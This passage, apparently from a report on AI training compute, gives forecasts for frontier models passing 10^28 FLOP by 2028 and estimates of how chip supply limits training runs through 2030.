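| 5× | Frontier language models since 2020 | 3.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Under the central assumptions, the known record has a little under a two-in-three chance of passing 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will be above that level by then, with an interval of zero to eight. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first one appears during 2028.

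Projections beyond 2028 depend more on chip supply than on the past trend. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip production could support a training run of 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, with a range of 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Growth of 3.5× a year from GPT-6 Astra would reach about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2030, near the bottom of that range.
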